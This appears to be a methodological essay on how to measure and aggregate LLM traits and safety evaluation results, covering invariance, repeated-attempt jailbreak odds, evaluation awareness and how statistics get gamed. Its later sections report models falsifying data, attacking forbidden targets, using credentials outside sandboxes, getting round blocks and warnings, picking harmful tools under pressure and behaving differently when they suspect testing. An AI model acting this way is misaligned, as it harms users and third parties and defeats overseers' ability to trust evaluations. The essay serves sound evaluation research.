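If one prompt format adds half a point to every model's sycophancy score, scores from both formats will correlate equally well with flattery in deployment, because adding a constant does not change a correlation. An evaluator can therefore use either format to predict which models will flatter most, but cannot tell from the correlations that score levels are not comparable between the two.

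### Averages over questions that behave differently

In 2023, Robitzsch and Lüdtke made a broader case against the test, arguing that comparisons between groups can be meaningful and valid without invariance. In their analysis, invariance means that questions and groups do not interact, so no question is especially easy or hard for one group. However, an average is well defined even when they do interact. A drug can have a meaningful average effect even if it helps some patients more than others, provided the researcher says how much weight each kind of patient gets.

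They add that a question may work differently in one group for reasons that belong to the trait, in which case removing it would make the test less valid. They are especially critical of partial invariance, which relies on the questions that work the same way across groups to link them. With several groups, different pairs may be linked by different questions, so a comparison of Poland with Germany may rest on different evidence from a comparison of Poland with Austria.

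The data also cannot show which questions to trust, because more than one choice can fit the data perfectly. Suppose one family of models scores the same as another on two questions about sycophancy and 3 points higher on a third. An evaluator who distrusts the third question will conclude that the families are equally sycophantic, while one who averages all three will conclude that they differ by 1 point.

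Robitzsch and Lüdtke suggest treating such disagreement as an additional source of uncertainty. In the example, the differences of 0, 0 and 3 points have a standard deviation of 1.73, so their average has a standard error of 1.73/√3 = 1. The evaluator would report a difference of 1 point with a standard error of 1, which fairly reflects how little one can conclude from three such questions.

This position still requires equivalent questions. Robitzsch and Lüdtke want researchers to establish equivalence, for instance between translations, by examining the content and not just by running a statistical test. An evaluator who averages over prompt variants must likewise show that the variants are versions of the same question.

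A reply in the same journal showed that invariance does not guarantee a meaningful comparison either. Questions could measure sycophancy in one format and talkativeness in another, and still pass the invariance test if the loadings and intercepts happened to match. Factor analysis uses only the averages and correlations of the answers, which can be the same even when different traits produced the answers.

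So an evaluator can compare averages without invariance, and passing the test doesn't guarantee that the evaluator is measuring the same thing. But comparing averages is a weaker claim than attributing a trait. Saying that a model flatters users *because* it is sycophantic is a causal claim, which Robitzsch and Lüdtke's defence of averages does not support.

### Does the trait cause the responses or summarise them?

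A measure is *reflective* if the trait causes the responses, and *formative* if the responses make up the score. *Comparability of Formative Measures* (Sokolov, 2021) distinguishes the two by causal direction. Thermometer readings are reflective because a patient's temperature causes the reading on every thermometer. A consumer price index is formative because it is made up of bread prices, rents and train fares and does not cause them.

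The same average over prompts can have either meaning.

| | Reflective average | Formative average |
|---|---|---|
| If two wordings give different scores | At least one score contains error, or the wordings do not measure the same trait | Nothing is wrong |
| If the evaluator drops a wording | The estimate becomes less precise | The score changes its meaning |
| If an invariance test fails | The claim of a common cause is in doubt | The summary is still correct |
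| Can the score explain the responses? | Yes, if the trait exists | No, because it consists of them |

Model B's average compliance of 10% comes entirely from one wording in ten. The figure is correct as a formative summary, but as a reflective measure it wrongly suggests that B has a mild inclination to comply on every wording. The formative average can still predict B's behaviour on new wordings, but only if the evaluator drew the tested wordings at random from the same population as the new ones. B doesn't need to have a trait for this to work, because the prediction relies on the sampling.

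Rudnev describes Welzel and Inglehart's defence as close to the formative approach. Meuleman and colleagues object that its defenders give too little theoretical argument for treating values this way and ignore how much harder it makes validation. *Advancing Comparative Research*, an editorial on survey methods, says researchers should use theory to decide whether the approach fits before they test for equivalence. The order matters for language models too, because an evaluator could otherwise call a model honest, see the invariance test fail, and then claim that "honesty" had always meant just an average over prompt variants.

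### Changing a possible cause

An experimenter who suspects that responses share a cause can try to change that cause and see whether the responses change too. Zhang, Wang and Su (*From Representations to Behaviors*, 2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each Big Five trait, they generated 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation and looked for features that were active much more often on one side of the pairs than on the other.

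The conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of the 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of the careless ones. After both sets were thoroughly paraphrased, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature does not depend on particular words. The neuroticism feature was less robust, and the difference between its two counts fell from 274 to 151.

Zhang and colleagues then increased or decreased each feature while the model gave advice in a separate set of everyday situations. The table shows the share of valid answers in which the model picked an option that expressed a high level of the trait.

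| Trait | Feature pushed down | No change | Feature pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

For every trait except openness, the answers moved noticeably in both directions, and at least 94% of them remained coherent and usable. A reflective trait should behave like this, because its indicators share an internal cause. A price index has no such cause that an experimenter could increase to raise the price of bread, rent and train fares together.

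The experiment does not show that these features explain the model's ordinary behaviour or the differences between models. Alcohol changes how people act in many situations, but it does not explain why some sober people are more outgoing than others. The percentages are also averages over all situations, so a feature might have a large effect in some and none in others.

### If this situation, then that behaviour

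Even a single lasting cause can produce different behaviour in different situations. In 1995 Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that a person's stable characteristics include patterns of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour". *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) gives the example of someone who becomes anxious under stress and more outgoing in company. On this theory, behaviour that varies between situations is still consistent across similar ones.

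An average doesn't show which situations lead to a behavior. Two children may hit others equally often, one when classmates tease him and the other when adults tell him off. Their average aggression is the same, but a teacher who wants to prevent a fight needs to know what provokes each child. Fleeson's distribution of momentary states has the same limitation, because it records how often each state occurs but not in which situations.

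Harry and Feng add a person-specific part, activated by the context, to the situation term in their equation for behaviour. This matters because we learn little about anyone's character from a response that everyone shares, such as speaking quietly in a library. An individual if-then pattern appears when people respond differently to the same change of situation.

Now take two imaginary models, H and J, and test each on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

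| | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 98% | 50% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 2% | 50% |
| Average refusal rate | 50% | 50% |
| Difference between the two kinds of request | 96 points | 0 points |
| Requests handled appropriately | 98% | 50% |

Models H and J have the same average refusal rate. If we required a constant refusal rate on all prompts, H would fail even though it has exactly the disposition developers want, and J would pass even though its refusals don't depend on what the user asks for.

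Defenders of invariance can reply that they demand constancy only across prompts with the same meaning. This answer removes most of the conflict. Let E[Y | c, v] be a model's true average score in situation c under wording v. The requirement is then that for any two wordings v and w of the same situation,

|E[Y | c, v] − E[Y | c, w]| ≤ margin

while the score may change as much as it likes from one situation to another. The trait is the whole pattern of scores across situations, and the invariance test applies to each situation separately. Sometimes the evaluator can also turn the pattern into a constant by changing the scoring rule. H handles 98% of requests appropriately whether they are harmful or harmless, but this works only if the evaluator knows what counts as appropriate.

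Under the if-then view, anyone can describe an inconsistent model as having a complicated pattern. For example, the rule "if the request has wording 7, then comply" fits Model B perfectly. To prevent this, the evaluator has to define the situations by their meaning before seeing any scores, and the pattern has to recur on new wordings. The evaluator can check for recurrence by estimating each situation's score from half of the wordings and measuring how well it predicts the score on the other half.

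### Do language models have such patterns?

To show that a model has its own if-then pattern, an experiment needs to find that the model's behaviour changes with the situation, that the change recurs when the situation is reworded, and that other models change differently. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* provides evidence of the third, because no single ranking of its nine models held across five deployment contexts.

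In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a Big Five questionnaire before and after placing them in twelve imagined situations. Six were places, such as a bar or a campus, and six were life events, such as divorce or losing a job. The clearest result came from GPT-4o-mini after an imagined divorce. Its extraversion score fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism score rose by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60. The confidence intervals for both changes exclude zero.

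Much of the remaining data is hard to use. According to the text, some places raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores by up to 10 points, but in the detailed results every effect of a place on a model is smaller than its standard error. For Claude Sonnet 4, the detailed effects of life events are almost exact multiples of the human figures, about 1.3 times as large for openness and 1.5 times for neuroticism. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. The detailed results for Claude also show a slight fall in neuroticism after divorce, while the text gives a rise of more than 14 points.

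The prompts limit what we can conclude from even the clear result. Yu and colleagues told the model to immerse itself in the situation, said that the situation might influence its answers, and showed it its earlier scores. A model that reports more anxiety may simply be following instructions and playing a divorced person. The researchers also used one template for all situations, so they could not check whether the pattern holds when the prompt is reworded.

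A limited scale can produce what looks like an if-then pattern. In a further test, the researchers assigned GPT-4o-mini different personalities and found that divorce raised its neuroticism score by 6.2 points when the assigned personality was low in neuroticism, but lowered it by 2.7 points when the personality was highly neurotic. They conclude that the assigned personality shapes how the model reacts. However, the neurotic version started at about 55 out of 60 and had little room to rise, while the calm version started near the bottom of the scale.

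Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, avoided telling the model how to react. They drew on situationism, the view in moral psychology that minor circumstances, such as the smell of cinnamon rolls or the noise of a lawnmower, influence moral behaviour more than character does. They inserted one of 60 distractors before a moral question. Half were short stories and half were pictures, and none had any bearing on the question. Some were pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant, such as a story describing a bad smell.

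In one test, four models chose between two actions in scenarios such as whether to help a hit-and-run victim. Where one action was clearly right, adding an unpleasant story lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing it by more than 30 percentage points on average, compared with no story. Most of that drop came from adding any story, whatever its mood. Compared with neutral stories, the largest drop for any model was a little over 10 points, and for Llama-3.2-3B even pleasant stories lowered the probability.

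Distractors affected GPT-4.1, the strongest of the four models, less than the others. They had no significant effect on it in two tests that asked for judgements of other people's behaviour, but unpleasant stories made it choose the right action less often in the clear-cut scenarios. Where the researchers tried step-by-step reasoning, it reduced the effects but did not eliminate them. An instruction to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and for two models it made the effect larger.

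These shifts are systematic, since unpleasant stories pushed all four models in the same direction. They follow an if-then pattern in which a model acts less morally if something unpleasant comes first. This pattern counts against the claim that a model has good moral judgement, because what comes first should not matter. All four models also share it, so it does little to distinguish their characters.

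The irrelevance of the stories is debatable, and Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that moral irrelevance is subjective. In one case, Qwen3-4B reasoned that a story about an untidy roommate might affect the user's decision by putting them in a bad mood. The model was apparently predicting what the user *would* do, not judging what the user should do, and mood is relevant to that prediction. The same shift in scores can therefore come from a lapse in moral judgement or from a different reading of the question, and only a prompt that rules out the predictive reading could separate the two.

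### Is invariance irrelevant to simulated personality?

Some researchers reject the invariance test when a model plays a person. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) have models answer personality questionnaires as invented people, aiming to replace human participants in social experiments. They call it "both trivial and irrelevant" to use factor analysis and invariance to judge how well a model does this.

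They argue mainly that human data often fail the test too. They cite studies in which the fit for extraversion and openness was poor in many countries, and in which one questionnaire had only configural invariance across cultures. To pass, a simulation would have to resemble people more closely than some groups of people resemble each other. They add that a pass-or-fail test cannot show whether simulations are getting better, which is what developers need to know.

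This is a good argument against treating a failed test as proof that a simulation is useless. However, the CFI measures degrees of fit, so it can in principle register improvement, though it was an erratic guide in the tests by Sühr, Samadi and colleagues. The simplest version of the human factor model fitted GPT-4 much better than Llama 2 and almost as well as people, which looks like progress. But the version with sub-factors fitted Llama 2 best of the three language models.

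Bai and colleagues propose comparing how average trait scores change with age in the simulated and the human population. This comparison also needs an assumption about invariance. If a model gives every character the same level of agreeableness but exaggerates agreement when it plays older people, the simulated agreeableness scores will still rise with age and could match the human curve by accident.

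Matching curves also would not show that individual characters are coherent. A simulated population could have the right average extraversion at every age even if its members agree both that they are talkative and that they are quiet. That may not matter to a researcher who only wants averages by age, but it would ruin a study of how extraversion relates to other traits, because the relations within each simulated person would be wrong.

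Bai and colleagues explicitly exclude the model's own personality from their argument, so a developer can't use that argument to dismiss a failed invariance test of a model's default honesty. In that test, the model has no human population to imitate, and the question is whether it has the trait at all.

### Which failures defeat a trait claim?

Some failures of invariance undermine more of a claim than others. The table uses the example of a claim that a model is sycophantic, meaning that a lasting tendency explains its answers.

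| What the evaluator finds | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| One format raises every model's score by the same amount | Narrower: levels are comparable only within a format |
| One format shrinks the gaps between models | Narrower: the order within each format still holds, but the sizes of gaps are not comparable across formats |
| A few questions behave differently in one format | Narrower: the claim covers the other questions, or carries a larger margin of error |
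| Scores pile up at one end of the scale | Narrower: the test cannot separate the models at that end |
| The score changes with a relevant feature of the situation | Narrower: the model is sycophantic in some situations, for example about users' poems but not their sums |
| The questions do not vary together across models in any format | Defeated: the score summarises several different things |
| The answers follow the option labels, or agree with opposite statements | Defeated: a response bias explains them |
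| Scores for the same situation change unpredictably with each rewording | Defeated: only an average over a stated population of wordings remains |

A model that responds reliably to an irrelevant trigger is harder to classify. If an evaluator finds that a model is honest except when an unpleasant story comes first, and confirms this with new stories, the claim that the model is honest still holds in a narrower form, because anyone can tell in advance where it applies. By contrast, Model B complies on one wording in ten, and as long as nobody knows what sets that wording apart, the evaluator can list the nine wordings on which B refused but can't predict whether it will refuse on an eleventh.

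## What does each choice imply for safety evaluations?

Someone deciding whether to release a model usually needs to answer a narrower question than whether it has a trait in general, and the right statistic depends on that question.

| Question | Statistic that answers it | What goes wrong with another statistic |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents will deployment bring? | Average over prompts, weighted by how often users write them | The worst case applies the failure rate of one rare wording to all traffic |
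| Is a severe failure unlikely enough? | Upper confidence limit on the worst case or a high quantile, for a stated number of attempts | In an average, thousands of safe replies outweigh one disaster |
| Which of two models is safer? | Average difference on the same prompts, and how much it varies between wordings | Averages over different prompts mix differences between models with differences between tests |
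| What will the model do in a situation nobody tested? | A separate score for each situation, checked against situations left out of the analysis | The standard error of a pooled average can ignore how much situations differ |

### How many incidents?

If a model fails on 0.1% of test prompts and users send it 10 million requests, the expected number of failures is 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000. This number is the same whether the model fails at random on one request in a thousand or fails every time on one rare wording. Variance between prompts can be a reason to reject the claim that a model has a trait, but it doesn't change the expected number of failures.

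The forecast depends on how closely the test prompts resemble those in use. Suppose the model fails on only one kind of request, 10% of the time, and this kind makes up 1% of the test. The average failure rate is then 0.1%, which predicts 10,000 failures in 10 million requests. If the same kind makes up 0.01% of real traffic, users will see about 100 failures, and if it makes up 5%, they will see about 50,000. A confidence interval does not account for this error. Ten failures in 10,000 randomly drawn test prompts give a 95% interval of about 4,800 to 18,400 failures in deployment, no matter how much the test prompts differ from real ones.

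Most published safety tests are unsuitable for such forecasts because developers make them hard on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, repeatedly cautions that error rates on its difficult prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. However, OpenAI did try to reproduce ordinary traffic for one kind of use, its employees' work with its coding agent, Codex. It took 54,218 of their past tasks and removed the final turn from each conversation. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote a new final turn, while another language model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitoring model then graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4.

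Astra received 34 flags of severity 3 or higher, for actions such as deleting cloud data without asking. That is 0.063% of tasks, or about 6,300 flags in 10 million similar tasks. The rate may differ for outside customers, since OpenAI warns that they use the model differently from its employees. The simulation was also imperfect. A judge that compared each simulated continuation with the original picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, whereas 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

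### What can one reply per prompt show?

The same request can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests drew replies with more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single reply matched the verdict from many replies 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

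A change of label doesn't always mean a change in safety. A shift from refusal to partial compliance counts as a flip, and requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category. Judge noise alone explains at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. Extra runs can also raise the flip rate but never lower it, a weakness it shares with the range.

Larsen concludes that one reply per prompt is not enough for a reliable safety assessment. This is too strong for an incident forecast, which is most precise on a fixed budget when it uses one reply to each of many randomly drawn requests. But one reply per request is a poor way to find out which requests are dangerous. Even the most common label across repeated replies can mislead. On one request for harmful instructions, the model refused 3 times, partly complied 9 times and fully complied 8 times. The most common label is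 "partial compliance", yet a user who asked a few times would probably get the full instructions.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, estimates a failure probability for each prompt instead of giving a pass-or-fail verdict. The study compared a shallow test (about 90 prompts, with three replies to each at temperature zero) with a deeper one that used many more replies at temperatures up to 0.8. Models with similar scores on the shallow test could have substantially different failure rates on the deeper one. This is expected, because a model that fails 1% of the time on a prompt will pass a three-reply test of it 97% of the time. Some of the difference may come from the higher temperatures instead of the extra replies. Broadwater also counts incoherent text as a failure, so a high failure rate does not always mean harmful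 answers.

### Is a severe failure unlikely enough?

The average over prompt variants is representative of use only if users choose wordings without regard to whether they work. An attacker looks for a wording that works and then uses only that one, so its weight rises from almost nothing to 1. The worst case is therefore a better guide to deliberate misuse than the average.

Attackers can also try again. If a prompt produces a harmful reply with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n independent attempts is

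1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The three imaginary models from earlier all comply 10% of the time on average. Model A complies 10% of the time on every wording, B always complies on one wording in ten, and C complies 20% of the time on half of them. The table shows how often an attacker would succeed at least once.

| Attacker's method | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random wording, tried once | 10% | 10% | 10% |
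| One random wording, tried 15 times | 79% | 10% | 48% |
| A new random wording for each of 15 tries | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Each of the ten wordings, tried once | 65% | 100% | 67% |

Model A, the only one with an invariant score, is the easiest to break by regenerating the response to the same prompt. Regenerating never breaks B unless the attacker happens to start with the bad wording, but trying every wording on the list always does. An evaluator who reports a success rate over several attempts therefore needs to say whether the wording changed between them.

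OpenAI uses two statistics of this kind. The first comes from tests in which automated attackers adapt over a conversation. The model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attacks, and OpenAI plots the success rate against n. The second comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, and covers prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document are meant to hijack an agent. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, and a 27.0% chance against Sol.

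When a test of N independent requests finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N. Evaluators would therefore need to test about 30 million requests without a failure to show directly that 10 million requests will produce fewer than one failure on average. This is why they turn to forecasts from extreme value theory and to safeguards outside the model.

A small test can easily miss a rare behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, placed Astra in a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol did so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

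The upper limit also matters when a decision depends on a threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's models, discusses an estimate that AI had sped up the company's research by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate is below Anthropic's threshold of 2 for stricter treatment, but the interval includes values above it. The same reasoning applies to a measured rate of deception.

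### What a failed invariance test can defeat

"This model is reliably safe" means that E[Y | v] ≤ t for every wording v in a population of prompts, where Y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and t is the highest acceptable failure rate. "This model is dangerous" is true if the failure rate exceeds t on even one wording of a kind that could occur in use.

A failed invariance test shows that a model is not reliably safe if its failure rates on two wordings differ by more than t, the highest acceptable rate. No rate is below zero, so the higher one must exceed t. A smaller difference does not show whether the model is safe, because both rates may be acceptable. Passing the test does not establish safety either, because a model that always helps with an attack passes at any margin.

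Variation between wordings does not make a dangerous behaviour harmless. If Model B explains how to make a weapon in response to one wording in ten, its developer could correctly say that B has no stable disposition to comply and that the result does not generalise to other wordings. But anyone who uses that one wording still gets the instructions. Failing the invariance test rules out a claim about B's character, but there is still evidence that B gave the instructions.

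The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against simulated targets outside the task, such as open-source software projects. Its methods included inventing identities to win developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. This result is useful to anyone who writes instructions for Astra, but the 60 attacks still matter for safety because some users will leave out the explicit restriction.

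The asymmetry has limits. An apparent failure may be a judge's mistake, so an evaluator should confirm it with fresh runs and a human reader. The prompt must also be one that someone could plausibly write. A failed invariance test counts against alarming claims about character as much as reassuring ones. If a model schemes under one wording but under none of its paraphrases, an evaluator can conclude that it schemed on that prompt, but not that it is a schemer.

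### Which of two models is safer?

To rank two models, an evaluation should give both the same prompts and measure the difference between them. Even then, the order may depend on the prompt. OpenAI tested four models on workplace tasks, such as handling email and sales records, with and without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The table shows how often each model caused an outcome such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak.

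| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra is safest in both columns, but its lead over Sol shrinks from 15.4 points to 5.0. Sol and Luna swap ranks, but the gap between them is under one point in each column and may be noise, so these results don't show which is safer. Adding the policy also changes the meaning of the prompt, and users get the policy by default, so the second column matters more to a customer than an average of the two.

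Close results in other safety evaluations need the same caution. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often Anthropic's models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed computing environment). Over more than 1,800 scenarios, the rates were 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. If the results are independent, the 0.2-point gap between the first two has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the data don't show which model has the lower rate. The improvement over Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be sampling noise.

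A comparison can also favour the newer model if the developer chose prompts that beat the older one. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on a different 5% of requests. On a test built from the first model's failures, the first model will fail every request and the second will fail about 5%. OpenAI says it expects its older models to score low on one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) because the attackers designed the prompts to defeat those models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training. This guards against Astra having learned that attacker's methods, but it doesn't remove the bias from selecting prompts that beat Astra's predecessors.

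In the Codex simulation, Astra had 34 severe flags, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the counts are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A failure of measurement invariance between the models could still explain some of the gap. OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and elsewhere reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. With invented detection rates of 80% for Sol's severe actions and 40% for Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 and 85. Many severe actions are visible without the chain of thought, so the real difference in detection may be smaller, but ranking the models by flags still assumes that the monitor detects both equally well.

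### What will the model do in new situations?

Running one situation thousands of times provides little evidence about how a model will behave in others. The relevant sample size for a claim about new situations is the number of situations tested, just as the number of wordings matters for a claim about new wordings. If a model behaves perfectly in six randomly chosen situations, the 95% upper limit on the share of situations in which it misbehaves is still 39%, however many times the evaluator ran each one.

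OpenAI's tests of whether Astra respects restrictions gave very different results in different situations. The table shows the rates at maximum reasoning effort.

| Situation | Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewing model has blocked an action | Retrying it or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access error appears | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
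| A very hard hacking task has an easier, forbidden target nearby | Attacking the forbidden target | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI itself says that the zero in the last row gives limited evidence about other tasks. In AISI's hard hacking challenges, Astra attacked forbidden targets in 12% of runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. A better forecast would draw on many kinds of situations. The evaluator can test it by leaving out one kind at a time, predicting its failure rate from the others and measuring the errors.

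*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) varies the situation across 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and models that spread copies of themselves. In each scenario, an agent has a task and two tools that could complete it. The prompt explicitly warns against one tool and describes the harm it would cause. The permitted tool returns an error whenever the agent uses it correctly. Each scenario is combined with each of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of resources or a threat to the agent's survival, which makes 5,874 tasks. The score is how often a model chooses the harmful tool.

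The four highlighted models, which newer ones have since replaced, all chose the harmful tool more often under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest propensity of the four. These percentages describe what a model does when the safe route keeps failing, so they are not incident rates. To forecast incidents, an evaluator would also need to know how often the safe route keeps failing in use.

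Adding pressure changes the meaning of a prompt, because a deadline is a fact about the situation and can reasonably change how an agent works. But the warning about the harmful tool still applies, so the right choice of tool stays the same. The rise in the score is therefore an if-then pattern rather than a failure of invariance across wordings, but it still contradicts the claim that the model is safe in all these situations.

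The same researchers also gave harmful tools innocuous names. In one case, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tools' functions and the explicit warnings didn't change, but the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Renaming a tool is much closer to a paraphrase. An agent that understood the warnings would treat the two tools alike. "Force" suggests a break-in and "enable" suggests a standard feature that the operator approves of, but the warnings contradict the second suggestion. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on alarming words than on reasoning about consequences.

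The average over the two naming styles, about 38%, describes neither condition. A developer whose software has bland function names should use the 59.3% figure. Comparing the two styles also shows that a safety test full of alarming names can make a model look more careful than it is.

### When the model recognises the test

All these statistics assume that the model behaves in deployment as it does in the test. This is invariance across two formats, the test and deployment, and it requires the same model to have nearly the same expected score in both. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this *evaluation invariance*, meaning that the model behaves consistently whether or not it believes it is being evaluated.

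Rewording the prompts does not test whether a model behaves differently in deployment if every wording still looks like a test. The average, the worst case and the range of its scores could all be steady across 1,000 paraphrases and still fail to predict how it behaves in deployment.

Recent models often recognise tests. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In OpenAI's Codex simulation, which looks more like ordinary work, the figure was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. It was 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Apollo also had little time for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

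How much this matters depends on how awareness changes behaviour. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, and let r₁ and r₀ be its misbehaviour rates with and without that recognition. The observed rate is

r = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, but recognises half of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those. It then misbehaves in 2% of the other half, so the test understates the danger by a factor of two. If it recognises 99% of runs, the factor is 100. An evaluator who counts only the runs where the model says it is being tested will underestimate the share it recognises, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

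To partly check whether awareness of being evaluated explained the difference, OpenAI left out every Codex task in which either model mentioned being evaluated. Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. Astra's advantage on Codex tasks is therefore not explained by awareness that the models mentioned, although awareness they did not mention might explain it.

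Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. According to Help Net Security, both said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't express. According to cheema, an investigator with tools for reading internal activations reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that awareness of a test seems connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts and Opus 5.5 in 36%. cheema finds the wording of these results confusing, and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better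 or worse, or by how much.

To estimate the effect, an experiment must change the model's belief that it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Researchers with access to the model's activations can suppress the features associated with being tested and rerun the scenarios. This increased misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had little effect in another Claude model, so a result from one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

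Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and if it attacks only when it correctly believes that no one can be hurt, the 12% overstates the risk. AISI could not yet tell how much this belief influenced the attacks. It also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their limits. A model that attacks whatever it believes to be fake could therefore do real harm when it is wrong.

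### How developers combine their results

OpenAI mostly reports a separate average for each alignment test, usually the share of runs with an unwanted behaviour. It does not combine these into an overall alignment score, which is sensible because the tests cover such different situations. But none of the averages quoted above separates variation between rewordings of one scenario from variation between repeated runs. A reader can't tell whether Astra's 19% on warnings means that it occasionally ignores every kind of warning or always ignores a few.

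Anthropic relies heavily on an automated behavioural audit. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the audit covers thousands of simulated scenarios and that Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model to date. Testing so many scenarios helps support claims about new situations, but a model can get the best overall score while getting worse at something.

In a separate set of tests, on misuse, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but those about tracking and surveillance worse. An average over these topics could show no change. Anthropic's overall conclusion is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, which is a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, not a statistic computed from the scores. thezvi agrees with that conclusion for the later Mythos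 5.2 but complains that it is unclear what result would have changed such judgements, especially on biological and cyber risk.

### How to game each statistic

Every one of these statistics gives a developer some way to improve the number without improving the model.

| Statistic | How to make it look better | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Add easy variants, or give the harmful ones less weight | Fix the weights in advance and publish the score for each variant |
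| High quantile | Add easy variants until the bad ones fall outside it | The same |
| Worst case | Test few wordings, or stop searching early | Fix the number of wordings and let an outside party search |
| Range | Test few wordings, or make the model equally bad on all of them | Report the level next to the range |
| Invariance test | Use near-identical paraphrases, a wide margin, or a significance test with few runs | Set the variants, margin and number of runs before seeing scores |
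| Success over n attempts | Choose a small n | Plot the result against n |
| Difference between models | Choose prompts on which the rival failed | Choose prompts without using either model's results |

A developer can lower even a high quantile of the failure rate by adding enough harmless wordings to the test set. Suppose 3 of 100 wordings always trigger a failure and the rest never do, so the 99th percentile of the failure rate is 100%. If the developer adds 300 harmless paraphrases, only 3 of 400 wordings trigger the failure, and the 99th percentile falls to zero.

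In an invariance test, a developer can also drop a variant on which the model fails by arguing that it describes a different situation. This argument is sometimes correct, as it might be for a prompt that adds a deadline, so people who have not seen the scores should decide whether to drop the variant.

Critics of a model can manipulate the results too. Someone who tries 10,000 wordings and publishes the one that worked has found a real failure, but readers may take it for a common one. A report of a worst case should therefore state how many wordings the evaluators tried and how they searched.

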